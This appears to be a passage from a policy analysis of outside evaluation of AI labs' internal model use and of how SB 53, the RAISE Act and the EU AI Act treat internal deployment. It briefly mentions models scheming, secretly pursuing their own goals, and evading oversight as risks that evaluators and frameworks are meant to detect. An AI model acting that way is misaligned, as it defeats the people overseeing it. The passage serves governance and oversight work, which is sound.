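Labs have good reasons to hesitate. Evaluators who work with several companies could carry secrets between them, and details of a safeguard could help an attacker get past it. GovAI replies that evaluators who work within the lab's own systems are under stronger security controls than those working elsewhere. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible. It also notes that evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) by working with many developers, but only if such reviews become normal practice.

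In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because outsiders who see only a judgement can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra also argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, and that outside scientists might balance speed and safety differently because they gain less from rapid progress. Cotra concedes that full openness isn't possible. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

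Cotra's argument is stronger for questions like what caused Anthropic's acceleration, where experts can examine the same data and disagree. Reporting only a conclusion works better for simple facts, such as whether the lab followed its own rule for expanding access. For a randomised trial, the lab could publish the plan, the size of each group, the results and margins of error, and let evaluators check the session logs privately.

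Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation works well only if it protects the evaluator's privacy as well as the developer's, because a test loses its value once the developer has seen it. In a trial, evaluators might add fake incidents to the logs to see whether the lab's reviewers notice them, and they would have to keep the fakes secret from the lab until the trial ends.

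Access does not guarantee independence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what its six METR evaluators publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. However, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator that earns much of its income from one lab may be reluctant to publish a result that could end the contract, so a fund that all the labs pay into would be better.

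### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

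The law doesn't define "extensively". A lab could argue that giving a model to 50 staff doesn't count, and perhaps that giving it to 400 for a month doesn't either. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most of the misbehaviour a trial would record falls far short of that.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses, and are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes the model available to others, so a model that never leaves the lab doesn't need one.

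SB 53 also protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, so a lab's written promise to let staff talk to evaluators would add to the law's protections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's approach, including on internal use. However, it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

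It is less clear whether EU law covers internal use at all. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models generally start when a company places a model on the EU market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, says these duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a chatbot sold in Europe might not qualify for this exemption. The recital adds that models posing systemic risk, which include the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

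The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and testing done before a model reaches the market. A lab could claim that its staff's use of an unreleased model is research, but that claim is hard to maintain if 400 engineers use the model for ordinary commercial work. The legal analysis *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives arguments for both readings.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta has refused. Human uplift studies are one possible evaluation method mentioned in the Code, but each company chooses which methods to use.

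Neither these laws nor the Code requires a lab to keep a comparison group when it gives staff a new model. Kwon and Casper identify a related weakness in rules that check a system at a single point in time, because internal systems keep changing. Delaney and colleagues have drafted a common format for reporting internal risks under the Californian, New York and European rules. A regulator could ask labs to use that format to state how they chose who got a model first, how many people kept the old one, and how often each model misbehaved. This would be easy for a lab that had run a randomised trial, and would require other labs to disclose that they hadn't.
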